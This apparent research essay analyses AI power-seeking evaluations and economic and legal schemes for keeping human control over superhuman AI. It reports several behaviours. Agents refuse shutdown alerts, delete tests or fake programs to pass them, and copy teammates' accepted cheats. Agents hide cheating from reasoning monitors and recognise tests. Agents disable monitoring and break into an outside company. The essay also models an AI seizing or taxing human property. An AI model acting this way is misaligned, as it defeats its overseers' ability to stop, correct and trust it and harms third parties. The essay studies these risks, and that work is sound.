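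The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models under test. To check that it could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told the same model to acquire privileges and keep going when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it catches blatant cases, but subtle ones are harder. The reviewers also read 51 tasks that the judge had passed and found nothing wrong. On that sample alone, the judge could still have missed power-seeking in up to 5.7% of the 2,749 tasks it passed, or about 157, which would raise the overall rate to 7%. The reviewers read more of these tasks, again found nothing, and assumed that the rest were harmless too.

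Refusals to stop were much more common than power-seeking. In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert that ordered it to abandon its task and included a code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts. Claude argued that someone had stolen the code, and GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, so they don't count toward Claude's power-seeking rate of 1.03%.

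Claude had some reason to be suspicious, since the alert arrived as an ordinary user's message and agents should distrust impostors. But while a system mistakes a real order for a fraud, its owner doesn't effectively control it. If the parcel company's directors ordered a halt and the system took them for criminals, they would need a way to stop it without its agreement.

Cheating on the tasks was also more common than power-seeking in some models. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling with a task for 15 turns, and GPT-5 mini built a fake program that gave the answers a test expected. Grok 4 Fast didn't cheat, apparently because it gave up on hard tasks early, and it never completed more than 43% of its work. But more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, at least 75%, and cheated far less than the two GPT models.

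Two of the four sets of instructions included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat didn't raise power-seeking overall, but when Claude's score fell below 70%, it went back to repair earlier failures and gave the threat as its reason. That counts as self-preservation, but it is also roughly what an employer would want such a threat to achieve.

### Cheating that spreads

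Both studies tested agents working alone, but companies increasingly run them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see how one agent's cheating affects others. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules prohibited cheating and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

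Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that works. Both probably matter, because some agents still copied cheats that had been caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

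Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

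Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 14% of the 100 agents cheated even though researchers had told them not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

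None of these agents was trying to gain power. But a company that tested its agents one at a time might measure a rate of 7%, then see a much higher rate when they worked as a team. For example, if one depot's agent falsely marked parcels as delivered and the company's system accepted the entries, every other depot's agent could learn to do the same.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scoring worked, not stealing the answers. A narrow goal such as a test score can therefore lead agents to act far outside their task.

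METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have on a small scale, but couldn't have made such an operation hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months as capabilities improved.

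### Models that recognise a test

A low rate means less if the model knew it was being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave such awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. That model took no shortcuts in one study and had a rate of about 1% in the other, so those results are weaker evidence than they look. However, one Gemini agent suspected a test and took the shortcut anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always lead to good behaviour.

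OpenAI also reports that, after a lot of training, one of its models reasoned so elaborately about what a test might reward that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was being tested.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, that its actions during training could shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A misaligned system could use the same reasoning to protect its own goals by behaving well until training ended.

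### From low rates to superhuman AI

A low failure rate can still produce many failures. Suppose the parcel company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day, one task in 1,000 offers a useful but forbidden shortcut, and agents take 2% of those. They would take two shortcuts a day, or 730 a year. If one in 100,000 of the shortcuts taken causes a disaster, the company has less than a 1% chance of a disaster each year, but ten thousand such companies would together have about 73 disasters a year.

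An average can also hide how failures cluster. Two systems, each running as 100 copies, could both take forbidden shortcuts 2% of the time. In the first, about two copies misbehave on any occasion, and the other 98 could report them. In the second, all 100 misbehave together on one occasion in 50, which is far more dangerous. A test that runs one copy at a time can't easily distinguish the two systems. Existing agents show some clustering. Three of the seven jobs in *Instrumental Choices* produced 85% of the shortcuts, and in Vaid's networks 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

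These results count against the strongest claims about power-seeking. If having almost any goal were enough to make a capable agent grab resources, the agents in both studies would have done it much more often. But the studies lacked the conditions that matter most in the theory. The runs in *Instrumental Choices* lasted at most half an hour of working time, so agents had little time to benefit from extra resources. No agent had a realistic chance of taking complete control, and Tarsney thinks the argument is strongest for agents that do. Agents took more shortcuts when these were useful or necessary, and a superhuman system would find useful ones that today's models can't see or carry out.

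Developers have commercial reasons to reduce such behaviour, and they can make progress. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, though it still sometimes gave auditors false measurements. A simple reminder can also help. In a follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took forbidden shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they were also reminded to report the problem instead.

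But this pressure works only on misbehaviour that developers can detect. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers penalised agents whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Suppose an agent cheats on 5% of tasks and its developer detects 80% of those cases. After training against the detected cases, the detected rate falls from 4% to zero. The true rate might have fallen to 1%, or it might still be 5% because the agent has learned to hide all its cheating. The developer would report the same score either way, and a buyer would pay the same price.

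## Would superhuman systems trade with people or take from them?

Suppose training fails, and a superhuman system wants the parcel company's land, electricity and computers for its own purposes. It could buy them or take them. Most people pay for what they want, partly because the police may catch thieves and partly because a shop that loses all its stock will close. Several writers think similar incentives could protect people from an AI system that didn't care about them.

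### From punishing theft to refusing to produce

Thompson models this choice with a superhuman AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc, and people own the zinc. He starts with people in a fairly strong position and weakens that position step by step.

At first, a government can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would gain most from a theft that went unpunished, less from buying the zinc, and least from a theft followed by punishment. In the model, the government punishes a theft only if this costs people less than accepting the loss. If the AI would take $10 million of zinc and punishing it would cost $4 million, the threat is believable, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishing it would cost $15 million, perhaps because the AI also runs the hospitals, the government would do nothing. The AI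 foresees this and steals. Thompson compares such losses to the crimes that societies tolerate because stopping them all would cost too much. (A government that expected more thefts might punish the first one even at a loss, but this version of the model has only one.)

The parcel company's directors would already struggle to make such a threat believable, because they can't run the business without their system.

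Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong for any government to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival. The local AI can take everything once and watch people leave, or it can take a smaller amount every year, which Thompson calls skimming. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have moved, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. The weight it puts on next year compared with this year is *δ*. Skimming forever is worth *T* ÷ (1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs* ÷ (1 − *δ*), so the AI skims if

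*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, the AI skims if *δ* is at least two-thirds. This protection works only if there is a rival that takes less. Thompson assumes there is, for instance because the rival needs less zinc. If all the AIs agreed to take the same amount, moving would achieve nothing.

In the third case, a single AI rules and people can't leave. The same formula applies, but *T* is now a tax, and *s* is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep mining. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay benefits when his subjects prosper. Thompson thinks a superhuman AI would probably be patient enough to tax, since it could keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. It might commit itself to a fixed tax so that people would produce more. He accepts that it might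 instead enslave people. They would hardly be safe in any ordinary sense, but he argues that a patient owner would still feed and educate them and give them medical care if this raised their output.

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no reason to leave anything for next year. People can still protect themselves by producing only what they need, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the AI values the zinc at 10 when it arrives and could get 8 now by looking elsewhere, it pays in advance only if it values a gain on the delivery date at least 0.8 times as much as the same gain now. Otherwise it leaves people alone with very little.

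The AI pays for zinc only when people can punish it or refuse to produce. If they can only move away, or can't even do that, it takes the zinc, and its self-interest only limits how much.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish theft, people can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

### How patient would the AI have to be?

A simplified version of the third case, which isn't Thompson's own, shows what patience means here. People produce the same amount every year, which we can call 1. The AI can take a share *t* of it every year, or it can seize one year's whole output, after which production ends for good. Taxing is worth *t* ÷ (1 − *δ*) and seizing is worth 1, so taxing is at least as good if

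*δ* ≥ 1 − *t*

The AI must give next year a weight of at least 0.7 if the tax is 30% and at least 0.9 if it is 10%, so an AI that sets a lower tax has to be more patient.

Even an AI that lived forever might not be this patient. If it could invest what it seized and earn 100% a year, one unit of zinc today would be worth as much to it as two next year, and *δ* would be only 0.5.

| Yearly return on what the AI seizes | Weight on next year | Lowest tax that beats seizing everything |
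|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.77 | 23% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 200% | 0.33 | 67% |

Byrnes expects AI workers to make the economy grow by far more than 100% a year, which would put us in the last two rows. Taxing people would be more attractive if their output also grew quickly, but people can't multiply as fast as AI workers.

### What if the AI could run the mine itself?

The larger weakness is the assumption that production collapses when people stop working. Superhuman AI could take the mines, fields and power stations and run them without us.

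Suppose the AI is very patient, with *δ* = 0.95. A 30% tax on people's output is then worth 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6. If the AI seizes everything instead, it gets this year's output and whatever it can produce from next year on.

| What the AI could produce itself each year, after costs | Value of seizing everything |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 (as much as people) | 20 |
| 5 | 96 |

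The AI gains more by seizing the mine than by taxing it, even if it is a much worse miner than people are, because it keeps all of its own output but gets only 30% of theirs through the tax. Patience now strengthens the incentive to seize, since a patient AI cares more about the future years in which it could produce more than the tax brings in. In Thompson's formula, *s* has become larger than *T*. His last case has the same problem, because the AI can take the mine even though it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined.

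Thompson gives part of an answer in a footnote, where he says that even if the AI were better at making zinc, it might leave the zinc to people and use its computing power on something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. He also considers an AI that supplies all its own needs and is indifferent to what people own. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still harm people through pollution. He suggests that they could pay it to stop, though it isn't clear what they could pay with if the AI needed nothing from them. An AI that needs no human workers may still want the land people live on.

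### Would it still hire people?

Thompson's footnote relies on comparative advantage, the idea that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or do 100 repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or do one repair. In the time the AI takes to do one repair, it could write ten reports. If the person does a repair in exchange for five of the AI's reports, both are better off. The AI has five more reports than if it had done the repair itself, and the person has five reports from an hour in which he could have written one.

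But the AI would never give more than ten reports in exchange, and it can write ten in 36 seconds, so an hour of human work is worth at most a hundredth of an hour of AI work. If AI work sold for $3.75 an hour, as in the earlier payback example, the person would earn less than four cents an hour.

Four cents might buy 36 seconds of a superhuman doctor's attention, which could be worth a lot. Food would be harder to afford. Suppose an hour of AI work uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A person who works ten hours can earn at most a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, but the food he eats that day contains about 2.3, and growing it takes more. He gains from the trade, but to survive he would also need some land, savings or help from someone else.

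Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about human work but accept that it depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it lacks chips, it might hire people to look after its server racks, because using its own computing power for that would leave less for finding primes. It could compensate them generously with energy or vaccine formulas, which it would have in plenty. If it lacks energy, it would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark", because every person it keeps alive uses up its scarcest resource.

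Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might remove the energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. That would help for a while. But there are infinitely many primes to find, so the AI could build enough chips to use the new energy too.

Comparative advantage explains why trading can be better than not trading, but not why it would be better than taking. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, but the threat of prison is what keeps her from taking his house.

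### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make trade more attractive than conflict. They want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their belongings. American law mostly denies AI systems these rights, so the owner of a misaligned system can delete or retrain it at will. In Salib and Goldstein's account, the system knows this and has a reason to strike first, and people have the same reason. They use these illustrative payoffs:

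| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish that side.

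Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from each such deal. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This leaves out any preference for having things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but if the preference is too strong, no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 in total. For the series to be worth 5,000, each deal must count for at most 0.06% less than the last. With one deal a day, the AI would have to value a payoff a year away at least about 80% as much as the same payoff today. An AI that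 could earn much more than 25% a year on what it seized would attack. Larger or more frequent deals would make peace easier.

Each side also has to trust the other. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI system should choose it if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that people will do the same. If trade is worth only 5,100, it needs to be about 91% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous. People would then be giving up some profit without being forced to, which would be good evidence that they meant to keep their word.

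Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less hostile. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research finding less conflict between countries that depend on each other economically. But these people and countries can hurt each other and have something the other side needs, whereas humans may not be able to hurt superhuman systems or offer them anything they need.

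Rights would also make it possible to punish an AI system in small steps. A fine could deter a system that has its own money, but would have little effect on one that expects to be deleted anyway. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AI systems from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They would also withhold any right to privacy or to make unlimited copies of themselves.

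Supporters of AI rights also hope that these rights would make AI systems more honest, because a system that can openly pursue its own goals has less reason to hide them. This would help with legal goals. But if an AI system could profit from secretly releasing a virus, the right to own property wouldn't remove that incentive, and might give the system a place to make the virus.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that a moderately powerful AI system might use its rights to become so powerful that it no longer gained anything from peace. They still think rights would reduce the risk overall, because in their model such a system would attack at once if it had no rights. That premise is doubtful, because the AI agents in the experiments described earlier had no rights and mostly followed the rules. If a moderately powerful system without rights would usually obey, giving it property could create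 a new danger.

### Would AI systems protect human property to protect their own?

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AI systems that own property would leave human property alone because, if they took it, any of them could be the next to lose its own. This argument does not depend on human labour having any value.

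Assadi's example is Alaska, where people and firms own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 American states could change the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing. In AXRP's episode *48*, he says that Russia's industrial output fell by 80% and its grain harvest by 40% when the Bolsheviks seized factories and farm produce after the revolution.

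But AI systems could respect one another's property and not ours. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that an obvious place to draw the line is between those who do useful work and those who don't. An AI system that did useful work could help rob people without expecting to be robbed next.

Assadi replied that if AI keeps improving, each generation of systems should expect to become obsolete and then have only its savings, as people do. A system that helps establish the rule that the useless lose everything therefore threatens its own future. This is a good answer if progress continues and older systems care what happens to them after they become obsolete. A system that could upgrade itself, or that wanted only to have good successors, would have less to fear from that rule.

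Filan then imagined that the best systems do 60% of the work and never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thought they might still hold back from stealing, because the weaker systems that do the other 40% could get scared and demand higher wages, go on strike or destroy their own computers. But the best systems could replace weaker systems with copies of themselves, which makes robbing those systems more tempting than robbing Alaskans. Assadi replied that some jobs might always suit small, cheap systems, so the strong systems would have to replace the weak ones with new weak ones.

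The history Assadi discusses is mixed. President Jefferson's government encouraged the Cherokee to take up modern farming, which needed much less land. They did, and President Jackson's government took their land anyway. Assadi calls the seizure irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to fight instead of negotiating. Yet the settlers' own property stayed secure, and they kept buying and selling land, including former Cherokee land. A property system can work well for its members for a long time while excluding others.

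Assadi considers Jefferson's plan for the Cherokee economically rational, but even that plan, as he describes it, was a partly forced sale that might have left them with a tenth of their land. He is right that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal families, for example, kept their estates throughout British rule. But people could still lose most of what they have.

Assadi's best reply is that the outcome depends on how the two sides meet. The British and the Tasmanians shared no law or government when they met, and the Tasmanians were almost completely wiped out. Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on a beach are also very unequal, but both developed under the same property law, and Amazon doesn't take his cart. If AI systems enter the economy gradually and work in the same firms as people, alliances may naturally form between groups that include both humans and AI systems.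 Denying rights to all AI systems would give them a common grievance and make conflict between AI and humanity more likely.

He hesitantly guesses that the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery is roughly 5 to 10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He says property rights would offer little protection against a single AI that developed very quickly and could supply all its own needs, because it would have no neighbours to alarm by taking from people.

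### A strong position that gets weaker

People would start with most of the advantages. They own the chips, capital, factories and power stations, and the first very capable AI systems may still depend on people for physical work. An AI-run company could try to build its own economy in a desert, but it would grow much faster by renting car factories and buying electricity from people.

Suppose such a company could double in size every year by renting factories, or spend three years building its own before it started to grow. After those three years, it would be eight times as large if it had rented. It might willingly pay a fifth of its income in tax to keep that lead, much as workers now pay for other people's pensions instead of becoming outlaws. But it might leave if the tax were 99%.

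The advantage fades as AI-run companies acquire their own factories. If people own 1,000 factories and AI-run companies start with 10 and double their number every year, the companies will own 1,280 after seven years. If people then refused to rent out their factories, the companies would lose less than half of the factories they use, whereas the same refusal at the start would have crippled them.

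People could also threaten to fight. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and AI systems each have a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of everything. Each side can expect to get 40% by fighting, so both should prefer a deal that gives them more. The first row below is their example, and the other rows apply the same calculation to a stronger AI.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that a war would destroy | What AI expects from a war | The most people could keep in a deal |
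|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

The AI has a reason to make peace in every row of the table, but the terms get steadily worse for people. People could improve the terms by making a war more destructive for AI than for themselves. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would help.

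A two per cent share of an enormous economy might still make everyone rich. But if people struck that deal while they were strong, the AI could demand a new one once they had become weak.

### What people would give up

Most of these arguments offer people safety or income, and they offer less control than people have now.

| Arrangement | What people might keep | Who would be in control |
|---|---|---|
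| People can punish theft | Safety and income | People, while the punishment works |
| Rival AIs compete for people | Safety and part of their income | The AIs, though people choose among them |
| One patient AI rules | Their lives and whatever the tax leaves | The AI |
| An AI must pay in advance | A basic living and perhaps good pay | People control their own work, but not the AI |
| AI systems have property and contract rights | Safety and perhaps great wealth | People and AI systems, with AI's share probably growing |

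Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AI would help bring about better economic outcomes. That could be true even if the rights left people with less control. Assadi expects AI systems to end up controlling most property whether or not we plan for it, because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn.

Today the parcel company's directors can retrain their AI system or delete it. If it had the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, it could refuse a job, keep its pay and sue anyone who deliberately destroyed it. The directors could end its contract and hire another system, as they could with a human manager, but they couldn't change its goals.

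Developers would also object to AI systems having property rights, since few companies would spend billions of dollars on a worker that could quit on its first day. Assadi thinks developers would respond by training AI systems to want to hand over their wages, which would give developers another reason to work on alignment. Filan objected that a developer who could do that could probably train the system to be safe. Assadi agreed that property rights would add much less if alignment were certain to last, but he expects the values of later systems to drift. He also suggests letting the developer keep a share of each system's earnings as a compromise.

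It might be hard to take rights back from AI systems. Salib and Goldstein aren't very worried about this, because they expect that if AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would unite against them and override their rights. They may be right, but an AI system could make the same prediction. It would then know that its property was safe only until people became frightened enough, perhaps by something a different system had done.

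## What would make keeping control pay?

The parcel company drops its $10 million review because a disaster would cost it $500 million and other people $4.5 billion. The same greedy directors would keep the review if they expected to pay at least $1 billion for a disaster, or if dropping the review earned them less. Laws, taxes and ownership rules can change those numbers, but somebody has to enforce them.

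### Charging firms for the harm they cause

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, makes a firm bear losses that would otherwise fall on others. It also affects how quickly the firm adopts new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. In this model, adoption should therefore start slowly and then speed up, but firms that don't bear all the damage adopt the technology too fast.

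Suppose an upgrade to the parcel company's AI system would earn $20 million in its first year, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would do $1 billion of damage. The company would pay $100 million of that. A year's trial at a single depot would reveal the fault harmlessly but earn only $2 million. If the company installs the upgrade everywhere, it expects to make $10 million after subtracting 10% of the $100 million, so it skips the trial. Society expects to lose $80 million, because 10% of the full damage is $100 million. The company would prefer the trial if it had to pay more than 18% of the damage.

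A court can make the company pay only if someone can show whose system did the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI visits him because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

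Their remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each legal act would need a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. If something went wrong, the certificate would lead back to the owner, who might have to pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

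An A-corp would also give its AI manager something to lose. Suppose an A-corp has $2 million and could gain $300,000 by dumping parcels that are expensive to deliver. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, a fine above $1.5 million would make dumping lose money on average. But if dumping would gain it $1 million, the fine would have to exceed $5 million, which is more than the A-corp has. The law could require a deposit or insurance to cover the difference.

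Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard their certificates, since a helper with other goals could steal the company's money and careless A-corps would go bankrupt. That may well be true, but the surviving A-corps would be those best at getting and keeping resources, and nothing in the process favours A-corps that their owners can still correct.

Competition would weaken the scheme if it were voluntary, because an unregistered agent avoids the paperwork. Arbel and colleagues want a legal mandate. Customers might do some of the policing. A landlord couldn't enforce a lease signed with an uncertified agent, so he would ask for the certificate even if the agent were based abroad. This wouldn't protect someone whose computer the agent broke into, because they would have no chance to ask for a certificate.

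### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

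The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had told the public about only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what happened.

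California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it instead counted each of a million misled users as one violation, the total would be $5 billion. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the risky practices.

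Taking a firm's profits reduces what it gained by skipping the precautions, whereas a fine adds to its loss from a failure. The amount to take would be hard to calculate here, because a test earns nothing by itself and the model that comes out of it may earn billions.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. A decision-maker would then still have to pay if the company went bankrupt.

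Suits like these could discourage developers from looking for safety problems. Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that expects its research to appear in a complaint has a reason not to publish it, or not to do it at all. To avoid this, a court would have to make hiding an incident cost a developer much more than disclosing it.

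The suit is an easy test of liability in one respect, because the victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and could investigate it. If OpenAI still pays little, liability is unlikely to deter harm that is harder to trace. If OpenAI pays a lot and its rivals pay nothing for similar failures, developers may conclude that they should avoid attention.

### Taxing the use of AI

Governments now raise much of their money from wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

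(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. With *ε* = 0.5, the maximum is about 46% when capital's share is 40%, and less than 10% when it is 90%.

Irwin and colleagues would replace some of that revenue with a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check how many tokens the developer had sold. If it couldn't verify the count from outside, it would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings.

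The tax is due where the customer uses the AI, so a developer can't escape it by moving its data centres. A tax on robot factories would be easier to avoid, because investors can build them elsewhere. But a firm that runs its own copy of a model buys no tokens, so it would avoid the tax, and Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also consider the objection that the countries that lead in AI could veto such taxes. The cloud company that checks the token count would depend on the developer for business, or might be the same company.

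To protect investment, the proposed tax would apply only to final consumers, so the parcel company would pay no tax on its planning system. Even if it did, a 10% tax would raise the price of an hour's AI work from $3.75 to about $4.13, compared with $40 for a human planner. The tax would therefore help government revenue more than it would help workers.

The tax wouldn't reward oversight either, unless the rate depended on oversight. Suppose the tax did apply to businesses, but a firm was exempt if outsiders checked its AI system. The exemption would save the firm about 37 cents an hour. That wouldn't cover the $2 human check in the earlier example, but it would cover an automated check that cost 20 cents.

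Whatever the tax rate, the government would come to depend on AI for its income, which is how the intelligence curse begins. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and want the tax passed before the curse takes hold.

### Giving citizens a switch

A government could also give people some control over the machines. Trammell and Ho rank schemes for sharing the income from AI by how much control over capital each gives citizens. Some of the ways I suggest each scheme could fail are my own ideas.

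| Scheme | What citizens control | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income (cash for everyone) | Votes for the politicians who tax the owners | The owners move, or politicians stop needing voters |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Votes for the government that holds the shares | Ministers use the fund for themselves |
| Universal basic capital (shares for everyone) | Their own shares, perhaps with votes | People sell the shares, or don't know how to vote them |
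| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can redirect, shut down or even destroy | Sabotage, or new machines without switches |

The order isn't strict. A large, democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might control companies better than millions of small shareholders. Both have an advantage over basic income because shareholders are owed dividends wherever the company moves.

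People who received cash could buy shares themselves, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should choose for them. One reason is that some people would save too little. Another is that widespread ownership protects everyone from a few powerful owners, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership protected the neighbours of gun owners. The state might also be able to invest, or install switches, more cheaply than individuals could.

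The switches are meant to give shareholders the kind of leverage that workers have when they can strike. Suppose each of the parcel company's 5,000 shareholders can stop a different one of its 5,000 vans. If 2,000 of them object to a decision, they can halt 40% of deliveries without asking the directors, a court or the AI system. The directors then have a reason to listen to shareholders, as they had a reason to listen to drivers when the company needed them. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that ways of destroying critical machinery would carry immense risks.

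The company would also have to put switches in new vans as its fleet grew. If the fleet doubled every year and the new vans had no switches, shareholders could stop only about 3% of it after five years. Rival countries might skip the switches to save money. But if the switches slowed a country's growth no more than cheap automated checks would, that country would fall only slightly behind its rivals in a decade.

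### Limiting what developers may build

Millidge would go further and prevent people from creating AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He would still allow agents that automate a business process or organise an event. He wants people to keep a monopoly on independent long-term planning.

A law against self-supporting AI could work without catching every agent if it made their expenses exceed their earnings. Suppose a self-supporting agent earns $5 an hour and pays $3.75 for its hardware and power. It saves about $10,000 a year, enough to buy a second $40,000 machine after four years. If data centres had to confirm that a person was responsible for every customer account, the agent might have to pay $6 an hour on a black market. It would then lose money and eventually shut down. But the agent could avoid the black market if even one country rented computers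 to anybody. The law would also meet resistance at home, because long-term planning is valuable work and firms would want to know exactly how much of it their agents could do.

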